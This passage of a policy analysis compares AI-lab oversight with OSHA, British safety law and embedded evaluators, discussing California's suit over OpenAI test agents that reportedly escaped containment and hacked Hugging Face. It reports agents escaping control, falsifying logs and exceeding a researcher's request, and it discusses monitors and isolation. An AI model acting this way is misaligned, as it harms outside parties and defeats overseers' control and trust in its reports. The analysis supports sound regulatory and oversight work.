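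The gap was partly deliberate. According to a California Legislature analysis, one amendment to the bill narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable up to a point, since an agency that received a report of every minor breach would soon have trouble picking out the serious ones.

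OSHA also limits mandatory reports to harm that has already occurred, such as a death or an amputation, but it can cite an employer for a dangerous machine that has not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power. Below the reporting threshold, the state can act under SB 53 only if the company broke one of the law's other duties, such as by departing from its own published framework or making a misleading statement about it.

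Governor Newsom's expert panel has recommended expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports. The state would have learned about the hack sooner with wider reporting, but that would not have made the conditions that led to the hack illegal.

### The four elements, before and after the intrusion

Suppose a new statute required frontier developers to keep their internal AI use free from recognized hazards likely to cause serious harm to people outside the company. Suppose also that an inspector had visited OpenAI in June 2026 and found the test environment as it was then. Could the regulator have proved a violation at the time? Could it prove one now against a company with a similar environment?

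| Element | June 2026 | After the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Fairly easy, if the regulator describes a specific arrangement | Easy |
| Recognition | Contested | Easy, against any frontier developer |
| Serious harm | Depends on what the statute counts as harm | Still depends on the statute |
| Feasible remedy | Contested | Easier for isolation, contested for monitoring |

To prove a hazard, the regulator would have to describe something the company could correct. "AI agents may escape" is too vague. It would be better to cite the company for running agents skilled at hacking, with their filters off, on a network with an imperfectly secured connection to the outside. An inspector might have missed the flaw in that connection, since OpenAI's own staff had not fixed it, but could have seen that the connection existed.

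The main dispute in June would have been whether the hazard was recognized. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI later called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack was the kind of strange conduct that an employer need not anticipate under *National Realty*.

The evidence against that argument is fairly strong. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. KQED also describes a test in April in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed environment at a researcher's request, then did more than the researcher had asked. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. A company could reply that Mythos had been told to escape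 and that a general worry is different from knowing that a particular environment is unsafe, and a judge might have ruled for either side.

Whether the AI industry recognizes hacking risks is no longer in dispute. When California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but under a general duty it would come close to conceding that the whole industry recognized the hazard. Another developer could not claim ignorance after July either, because industry knowledge counts even if the company itself has had no incident.

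The third element depends more on the statute's wording than on the evidence. If the statute copied OSHA's phrase "death or serious physical harm", the regulator would have to argue that the next escape could reach a hospital or a power grid. That is a plausible inference for agents that choose their own targets, but the only completed attack on Hugging Face caused no known injury. A statute that also covered serious damage to other people's computer systems would avoid this problem. The damage threshold would need to be well below SB 53's billion dollars, or the duty would miss the same incidents.

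After the intrusion, the regulator would still need to show that a feasible remedy existed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for intervening when a model misbehaves. A company that adopts a precaution has difficulty claiming that the precaution is impossible, as with SeaWorld's new limits on contact. In June, OpenAI might have said that the test needed its outside connection to be realistic, and the regulator would have needed an expert to show otherwise.

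Monitoring is less settled. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or rely on instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Under *National Realty*, following this common practice would not be a defense if experts knew of a better method. But the regulator would have to name that method and show that it worked against agents that falsify their logs.

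A general duty would thus have been much easier to enforce after the first serious incident than before it. OSHA's clause has the same weakness, since the proof that a hazard was real and recognized often comes from a death. A fatal factory accident usually harms a few people, however, while the AI laws exist to prevent harm on a far larger scale. The Hugging Face attack was minor by that measure, but a broad duty would be of little use against a hazard whose first incident was a catastrophe.

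### California sues under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters describes it as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's ban on unfair competition, which covers unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also cites a Civil Code section on public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that interferes with the public's safety or use of property. It does not cite SB 53.

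California argues that OpenAI misled consumers by claiming to test its models under strict control. It also argues that the testing endangered the public and disrupted local organizations and services. The state wants the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI test its models safely.

California's allegations would also support a general duty case. The state argues, in effect, that OpenAI recognized the hazard. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also says that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies on safeguards, which suggests that the company considered those safeguards feasible. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing,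 which NPR notes is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

These are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet answered them in court. Its spokesperson said the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. It is unclear whether a court will treat AI testing as a public nuisance.

California evidently could bring this suit under existing laws, which could be an argument against a new duty, but those laws have been slow to produce information. The state says its subpoenas produced publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. An OSHA inspector investigating a dangerous machine would by then have seen the machine and interviewed the people who ran it. Nuisance law can in principle stop a danger before it harms anyone, but the Attorney General would have to learn of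 the danger first, and in this case he opened his investigation after the attack had become public.

### Fair notice, and who decides what is "recognized"

A developer could object that a broad duty punishes it for breaking a rule nobody had written. The phrase "recognized hazard" gives an AI company nothing as specific as the guardrail height a factory owner can look up in a standard. The technology also changes so fast that last year's cases may be of little use in judging this year's models.

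Critics of the industry could make almost the opposite complaint. If a hazard counts only when the industry recognizes it, the industry's roughly five companies can influence what the law covers, because they employ most of the experts and hold most of the evidence. They might all run agents in weakly isolated environments, say nothing about it, and defend themselves by pointing out that nobody in the industry considered it dangerous.

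Published safety frameworks partly answer both complaints. A company that has described a risk in its own framework has notice of it and cannot easily deny recognizing it. SB 53 also prescribes some of the subjects, so every large developer has had to address in writing the risk that a model gets around its oversight. But a company can still describe that risk vaguely, and a framework about catastrophic risk need not cover lesser risks, such as an agent breaking into another company's database. A company may also redact trade secrets and security details, although SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years.

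Incident disclosures would add detail about how things go wrong. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would favor transparency even when it was unsure how significant an incident was. But Reuters notes that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

Reporting a hazard to the state does not necessarily inform other developers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized annual summaries. If one developer reported a new way for agents to escape, the other four might not hear of it for months, and they could honestly say they had not recognized it. The state could fix this by sending every developer a short notice that describes the hazard without identifying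 the company or explaining how to reproduce the attack. From then on, each recipient would have fair notice and could not claim ignorance of the hazard.

If a company's disclosures can be used to prove that it recognized a hazard, it has a reason to disclose less. A statute could limit this effect by allowing a disclosure to be used as evidence only for failures that happen after it. A company that reported a weak test environment in March would then face no penalty for having had one in February, but would face one if the same weakness remained in June.

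Lawmakers could also widen the duty to cover hazards recognized by the developer, the industry or independent safety researchers. Some of these researchers warned about models escaping long before July. But researchers have also warned about many other possible hazards, so a court would need some way to tell an established concern from a speculative one.

### Britain's duty to people outside the company

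The general duty in Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does not use the word "recognized". It requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". A separate section imposes a similar duty toward non-employees whose health or safety the business may put at risk. An AI statute would need something close to this second duty, because the people most at risk from an escaped agent have no connection with the company that ran it.

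"Reasonably practicable" requires an employer to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may decline a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. A developer that saved a week by leaving a test network connected to the outside would have trouble meeting this standard if the agents on it could attack other companies. It would have a better case for refusing a safeguard that removed a tiny risk but stopped most of its research.

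British prosecutors have less to prove than OSHA does. They have to show that the business exposed people to a risk, and the employer then has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This rule would help in policing internal AI use, because the developer has the logs and the engineers who know which safeguards it considered. The government lost *National Realty* because it had not worked out what the company should have done, whereas under the British rule the company would have had to explain why it could not reasonably have done more.

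British prosecutors can also act before anyone is injured. In a 1993 case against London's Science Museum, the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over bacteria in the museum's cooling system that could have infected passersby. The prosecution had to prove only that the public was exposed to a possible danger, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. By the same reasoning, a regulator could act against a developer whose AI test environment had a flaw that would let an agent escape, even if no agent had yet found it.

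The British duty is no clearer than the American one about what companies must do. Britain addresses this partly through official codes of practice, which describe acceptable precautions for particular hazards. A company that departs from a code has to show that it complied with the law in another way. CalMatters reports that California's panel recommended state standards for AI safety and security that refer to national and international ones. The state standards could play the same role as the British codes. They would take time to write, but they would be easier to revise than a statute, and the broad duty would still cover hazards they missed.

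The British wording would need one change for AI, because it protects only health and safety. It would cover agents that might shut down a hospital, but probably not agents that could only steal data or damage a company's software. As far as anyone has reported, the break-in at Hugging Face did only harm of the second kind.

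## Inspecting technically complex sites

Under a general duty, an inspector has to judge whether a company has done enough, even though the company understands its systems much better. OSHA has long had this problem at oil refineries and chemical plants. A refinery can run for years without a serious accident and then have one that harms people far beyond its fence. BP calculated that the worst chemical release from its refinery in Texas City, Texas, could reach 25 miles, and 550,000 people lived within that range. Refineries are also few by OSHA's standards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives counts of 144 and 203 for the whole country, depending on the definition. The Board, a federal agency, investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot punish anyone.

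### What the company must do, and what the inspector checks

OSHA's process safety management rules followed two disasters: the toxic release in Bhopal, India, that killed several thousand people in 1984, and an explosion in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 in 1989. Congress ordered the rules in 1990, and they took effect in 1992. They do not prescribe how to build a tower or a pipe. Instead, the company has to study its own process and keep it under control. Five of its duties have close equivalents at an AI developer:

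1. Hazard analysis. A team that includes people who know the process works out what could go wrong and what would prevent it. The company must resolve the team's findings and update the analysis at least every five years.
2. Management of change. Before the company changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must review the effect on safety, update its instructions and train the workers. Swapping a part for an equivalent one does not count.
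3. Mechanical integrity. The company must inspect and test important equipment and correct any defects.
4. Incident investigation. Within 48 hours, the company must start investigating any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so.
5. Compliance audit. At least every three years, the company must check whether it is following the rules and document how it corrected any failures.

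A mistake in the hazard analysis can undermine the other steps, as it did at Texas City. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid escaped through a stack with no flare to burn it off safely, and the explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's hazard analyses had never covered the risk of overfilling the tower. BP therefore did not treat the tower's level instruments as critical or prioritize their maintenance, and it started the unit with some of them faulty.

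OSHA designed a special three-part inspection for these rules. Inspectors check whether the company has a program for each duty, then whether the program meets the rules, and finally whether people follow it. An inspector could have read the tower's hazard analysis and the test records for its high-level alarm, and asked the operators whether the alarm worked.

This makes a complex plant easier to inspect, because the inspector can check the company's analysis instead of producing a new one. But the last part matters most. At Texas City, staff had checked off safety tasks on procedures and forms when nobody had performed them. An inspector who only confirmed that the paperwork existed would have found much of it in order.

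### What OSHA missed at Texas City

OSHA's instructions made these planned, comprehensive inspections the main way to enforce the rules. Each of its ten regions was supposed to nominate five sites a year, or about 500 over ten years. From 1995 to March 2005, federal OSHA carried out nine such inspections, none of them at a refinery. OSHA expected each to last weeks or months, but five of the nine took less than a month. State agencies carried out 48, including six at refineries.

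OSHA's records show at least ten incidents and ten deaths at Texas City in the twenty years before the explosion. The site had one planned process safety inspection, in 1998, under a local program. All its other inspections followed an accident, a complaint, a referral or a visit to another company at the site. Such narrow inspections rarely test whether a company's whole safety system works.

OSHA relied heavily on injury rates to choose which sites to inspect, and Texas City's recorded rate was a third of the industry average, even though workers had died there the year before. Minor injuries are common enough to count but are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it judged developers by how often their agents commit small breaches of policy. The Board suggested looking at how quickly a company resolves the safety problems it has found,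 which a regulator could also measure at an AI developer.

Few OSHA inspectors could have done the work anyway. An official in OSHA's Houston South office told the Board that the office had the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team, made up of three or four inspectors. The Board asked OSHA for national figures on such inspectors but did not get them.

After the explosion, OSHA inspected the refinery and found more than 300 willful violations, many of them breaches of the process safety rules. Those inspectors had the benefit of hindsight, but OSHA could probably have found violations on this scale a year earlier. Texas City is therefore good evidence that OSHA lacked capacity, and weaker evidence that inspectors cannot detect complex hazards. The risk of overfilling the tower would have been harder to detect, because only an inspector who knew how such towers fail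 could have noticed that a scenario was missing from BP's analysis.

### Building up specialist inspectors

OSHA responded with national inspection programs for refineries and later for chemical plants. In March 2007, its head, Edwin Foulke, promised more than 100 refinery inspections that year, according to EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019) describes OSHA's 2017 program, which covers both kinds of site and requires states that run their own workplace safety programs to take part. OSHA now picks sites using federal lists of plants with dangerous chemicals, past citations and the knowledge of its local offices, so a low injury rate no longer keeps a refinery from being picked.

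The 2017 program replaced the three-part inspection with a list of questions that OSHA keeps changing, so a company cannot prepare only for last year's questions. Changing the questions would be useful at an AI developer too. But OSHA can leave a hazard off the list because no one thought of it, just as BP did in its analysis.

OSHA also requires team leaders to have completed three process safety courses and taken part in six earlier inspections. Someone with less experience may check only simpler matters, such as training records. By 2019, OSHA had trained 411 federal and 293 state staff, but the federal staff had taken an average of only two courses each, so many of them could not have led a team. Twelve years after making its recommendation, the Board accepted these changes as an adequate response.

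Other governments had built stronger inspectorates by the time of the Board's 2007 investigation. Contra Costa County in California had five engineers, who inspected each of 48 high-risk plants every three years. Britain inspected each of its nine refineries every year, with teams that included mechanical and electrical engineers and specialists in human error. Each inspection took 80 to 150 days.

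If the British figure counts days of one inspector's work, matching it at five AI developers would take 400 to 750 days a year, or two to four full-time inspectors. A regulator with ten inspectors could do much more. Hiring that many is manageable, but the regulator would need people who understand model training, computer security and the ways an AI agent can defeat a monitor.

California told the Board that it inspected every refinery annually, but a serious fire broke out at Chevron's Richmond refinery in August 2012. An annual visit can be too short or too shallow to find one corroded pipe among thousands, so the number of visits is a poor measure of how well an inspectorate works. After the fire, California expanded Cal/OSHA's specialist process safety unit and funded it with a fee on refineries. Refineries do not choose their inspectors and cannot withhold the fee if they dislike them.

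### The same tools at an AI developer

Process safety management would transfer to AI fairly directly, because it regulates how a company controls a system without assuming what the system is.

| Process safety duty | Equivalent at an AI developer | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A written analysis of how each internal system could cause serious harm | Whether it covers known incidents, such as agents escaping from a test, and names a safeguard for each |
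| Management of change | A review before a system gets new tools, permissions or abilities, or less supervision | Whether the approved settings match the ones in use |
| Mechanical integrity | Regular tests of monitors, network isolation, logs and shutdown controls | Test results, and what happens in a live test |
| Incident investigation | Investigation of escapes, attempted escapes and altered logs | The original logs, and how long the company took to fix the cause |
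| Compliance audit | A check on whether the company follows the law and its own safety framework | Overdue corrections, and risks that the framework leaves out |

Management of change is the hardest requirement to adapt. Replacing a pump at a refinery is a discrete change, but a model in training changes continually, and nobody could review every version. A developer could instead set limits in advance, much as a refinery sets safe limits for temperature and pressure. The limits might cover which networks an agent can reach, how long it may work without supervision, and how well it may score on hacking tests. A change within the limits would only need to be logged, but one that exceeded them would need a review first.

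The company controls an agent's permissions, so software could block any change that exceeded them, but it has less direct control over the agent's abilities. Training can make a model better at hacking without anyone intending it, and the company will notice only if it tests for this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

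This schedule would catch some of the gradual change that worries Kwon and Casper, but perhaps too late. In their example, small changes after a January assessment add up by March. If the assessment was on January 15 and no single update counted as major, the next test would not be due until mid-April. A better rule would compare each version with the last one the company reviewed, so that a series of small changes would eventually trigger a review.

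A developer would also need to review changes to its organization. OSHA's rules don't require such reviews, and the lack of one mattered at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion there. After three major accidents in 2004, BP's executives asked for a further 25 percent cut in the refinery's capital spending, and BP did not formally review how its budget and staff cuts would affect safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to extend management of change to such decisions. According to a Board release for the twentieth anniversary of the explosion, this was the only one of its 26 Texas City recommendations still open. An AI developer might halve the team that reads its monitoring alerts, or let an agent approve code that engineers used to approve, and either change could matter more than a new version of the model.

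An inspector would find much of the evidence in records. Charnock and colleagues list information that developers should disclose about internal models, including what the models do, how long they run without human steering, who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and how it has tested its safeguards. The list also includes the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, which is especially useful to an inspector. The inspector could pick twenty recent changes, find the reviewer of each and ask what they looked at. If several had approved a thousand lines of code in a minute, the reported proportion would be weak evidence that experts were checking the changes carefully.

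Charnock and colleagues think developers can keep most sensitive details out of public reports and share them privately with regulators or trusted outsiders. OSHA's process safety rules treat trade secrets similarly, and having trade secrets does not excuse a company from its other duties.

Records can be wrong, as the screen that showed 7.9 feet was, so a regulator would need to test some safeguards itself, like filling the tower to see whether the alarm sounds. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. This shows that a skilled outsider can find faults in a few weeks.

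### When the inspector has a desk at the site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, where they can watch work as it happens without giving the plant time to prepare for a visit. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, argues for a similar arrangement at AI companies. It contends that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal system, and testing the model alone does not reveal those procedures.

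But resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Rust had clogged air filters in the reactor building, among other signs, but no one had traced them to the cause. The inspectors' access did not ensure that anyone would understand what they saw and insist on an explanation.

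A few weeks before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, outside consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen an organization change its leadership so often in so short a time. Their 2005 assessment found that many workers took the unsafe conditions around them as proof that cost cutting and production came before protection. The consultants heard candid views from inside the company and reported them to its leaders, but had no power to make BP act.

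### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Frontier developers have begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that promised outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the model's design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's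 findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs permission to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level of access, at which evaluators could publish without approval but would see less than METR does.

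Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The working conditions may be similar, but a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank cannot end the arrangement.

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations, each studying a different subject. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

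METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the agreed access. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes it.

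He calls all four good choices but argues that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. The limits on talking to staff are the clearest example. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

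OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. But Apollo cannot publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

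An OSHA inspector would not have to accept such terms, because withholding private interviews can count as refusing the inspection. The engineer who finds that an agent can change its own logs could speak to an OSHA-style inspector without the company's knowledge. Under OpenAI's terms, an engineer the company had not approved could tell Apollo very little before OpenAI learned of the conversation.

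Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work is still valuable, because readers will know which questions Apollo could not answer. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was useful partly because the investigators disclosed what they had agreed not to examine.

### California's plan for independent verifiers

California has started to regulate the evaluators themselves. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq describes in detail. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from carrying out a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so research on whether a model tends to deceive people might not qualify.

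The law also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit at the same company during the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary category of auditor, the independent verification organization. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the plan called these organizations "effectively super-auditors". The organizations must report annually on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence.

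Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 offers a mild incentive to do so, because if someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, having had an audit is relevant but does not decide the case. A developer might therefore commission an audit to improve its legal position, and would have little reason to choose the most demanding auditor.

On September 18, Newsom signed an order that brought forward several deadlines. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027. The deadline for opening the auditor registry falls later that year. The order also asked state officials and outside experts to study whether verifiers should work on site at frontier developers, and whether they should check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

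The resulting recommendations, published in November, would require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters reports that the state would license the verifiers and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would also consider assigning verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that verifiers would turn state standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. These measures and the proposed power to shut down a dangerous model all need new legislation.

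The proposal would bring verifiers closer to OSHA inspectors than the current voluntary evaluators are:

| | OSHA inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Proposed California verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | OSHA | Anthropic | OpenAI | Possibly the state |
| Talking to employees | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Freely with approved staff only | Depends on the legislation |
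| Who gets the findings | OSHA, which can issue a citation | The public, with narrow redactions | The public, with redactions and limits on what employees said | The state, without redactions |
| Power to compel a correction | Yes, subject to appeal | No | No | The state could act on the findings |

### Who should employ the experts

Private evaluators already have skills that a new public inspectorate would take years to acquire. METR, Apollo and Transluce have studied how models deceive their developers and evade monitoring. OSHA, by comparison, took more than a decade after Texas City to train enough process safety inspectors to satisfy the Chemical Safety Board. Several organizations with different specialties may also notice problems that a single agency would miss. A developer may speak more openly to researchers it respects than to an official who can fine it, and Anthropic has given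 METR wider access than any American law now requires.

However, much of this depends on the developer's goodwill. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Even an honest evaluator might choose a less awkward question or accept a redaction it could have fought.

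Evaluators can depend financially on the developers they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. AB 1405's rule on business interests might bar Accenture from a covered audit of Anthropic, depending on how strictly the state reads it.

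Even a nonprofit that takes no fee can depend on the company it investigates for equipment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI processing that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model that did the processing belonged to the same family as the agents under investigation. An OSHA inspector brings the agency's air sampler rather than borrowing one from the factory. An AI inspectorate would need its own computing budget and preferably models from more than one developer.

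OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified. Such an auditor at BP in 2004 could have confirmed that the company had updated its hazard analysis on time without noticing that the analysis left out the overfilled tower.

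A small government team could work with private evaluators rather than replace them. The team would choose the subjects, assign the work and read the unredacted results, while METR or Apollo did most of the testing. It would still need a few people with enough technical skill to see when an evaluator had missed something or gone easy on a company. It would also need power over access, because even an evaluator assigned by the state may find that the relevant employees are unavailable. A fee like the one California charges refineries could fund the evaluators. Developers would pay the state, which would decide who received the money.

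## Penalties, cooperation and orders to stop

OSHA relies mainly on fines to make companies correct violations, and most of its fines are small. The maximum is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one, according to OSHA. An employer that misses the deadline for correcting a hazard can owe another $16,550 for each day of delay. The limits usually rise with inflation, but Occupational Health & Safety's *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (2026) reports that OSHA did not raise them this year.

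The typical fine is much lower. According to AFL-CIO figures reported in EHS Today, the average penalty for a serious violation in fiscal 2025 was $4,678 for federal OSHA and $2,720 for the state programs. Even when a worker died, the median federal penalty was $16,550, the same as the maximum for one serious violation.

OSHA has also widened its penalty discounts. Keeling (2026) said in *ASSP 2026 Conference & Expo Remarks* that businesses with up to 25 employees now get a 70 percent reduction, which was previously limited to those with up to ten. Employers of any size can get a new 15 percent reduction for fixing a hazard promptly. A frontier developer would be too large for the first discount but could easily earn the second, since revoking an AI agent's permission may take only minutes.

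The Act's criminal penalty applies only if an employer willfully violates a standard or regulation and the violation kills an employee. The maximum prison sentence for a first offense is six months. OSHA's *Penalties* (2019) notes that a later law raised the criminal fines. A willful breach of the general duty clause is not a crime under the Act, even if a worker dies. An AI law that copied both provisions would therefore have no criminal penalty for breaches of its broadest duty.

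Prosecutors have brought 144 cases over worker deaths under the Act since 1970, fewer than three a year. The AFL-CIO says the current administration has not referred any cases for prosecution. Keeling has still promised a criminal division for the 2 to 5 percent of employers who, he says, deliberately exploit workers and evade the law. *OSHA Assistant Secretary David Keeling Outlines Strategy for Enforcement, Modernization* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Keeling would rather see these employers in jail than raise their fines.

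### What BP paid after Texas City

OSHA can impose much larger fines by counting each violation separately, as it did with BP. After the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP agreed to pay $21 million, then a record. It also agreed to hire an independent auditor and carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations. Four more people died in separate accidents at the refinery over the next three years, according to OSHA's history of the case.

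OSHA returned in 2009 and cited BP for 439 new willful violations and 270 failures to make the promised corrections. It proposed $87.4 million in fines, but OSHA's lawyers soon found that 29 of the 270 failures were duplicates caused by a clerical error.

| Citations | Proposed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, after the explosion | $21 million | $21 million |
| 2009, failure to make promised corrections | $56.7 million, reduced to $50.6 million after the error | $50.6 million |
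| 2009, new willful violations | $30.7 million | $13 million for 409 of the 439 violations |

In the last settlement, BP paid about 54 percent less than the $28.6 million OSHA had proposed for the 409 violations involved, at $70,000 each. Safety News Alert reports a 58 percent reduction, but that figure compares the payment with the proposed fine for all 439 violations. The fines for failures to correct were higher, at $210,000 each, and OSHA did not reduce them in the settlement.

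BP also had to spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery, about ten times the $50.6 million fine. Under the 2010 agreement, it hired independent experts to monitor its progress, sent OSHA quarterly reports and let the agency contact its boards directly, according to the Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010). BP might have spent some of the $500 million anyway, but the threat of further litigation gave OSHA much more influence over the refinery than the fine alone would have. In 2012, the agency confirmed that BP had corrected all the outstanding failures from the 2005 agreement. The 2005 fine had achieved much less, since BP paid it without making all the promised corrections.

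### When a fine is large enough to deter

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is greater than what it would gain by breaking it:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the breach

An average employer under federal OSHA has about a 1 in 191 chance of being inspected each year. Multiplying this by the $16,550 maximum for a serious violation gives an expected fine of about $87 a year. With the average penalty of $4,678, it is about $24. In either case, an employer that saves $500 a year by leaving a guard off a machine would save more than it could expect to pay in fines.

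The calculation leaves out some reasons to comply. Injuries raise an employer's insurance costs, and a serious accident or a complaint makes an inspection much more likely. But an inspector who visits may miss the violation. Watson notes in a paper on OSHA enforcement that some firms choose to risk fines rather than comply.

The chance of being caught could be much higher at a frontier developer. But even if it were certain, a company of Anthropic's size would earn back a $1 million fine in about 11 minutes, based on the annualized revenue of $47 billion, or about $89,000 a minute, that Anthropic reported in May 2026. If breaking the rule raised its revenue by 1 percent for a single day, it would take in an extra $1.3 million. Some of that would go on costs, but a breach that lasted a week would still be profitable after the fine.

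Having only a few developers to watch therefore makes breaches easier to detect, but it can raise the chance of detection from 1 in 191 to certainty at most. Any further deterrence has to come from larger penalties. Even certainty is optimistic, because inspectors who sample an agent's tasks will miss most rare breaches. If they caught one breach in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large to deter as much as it would if they caught every breach.

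The legal maximums vary enormously:

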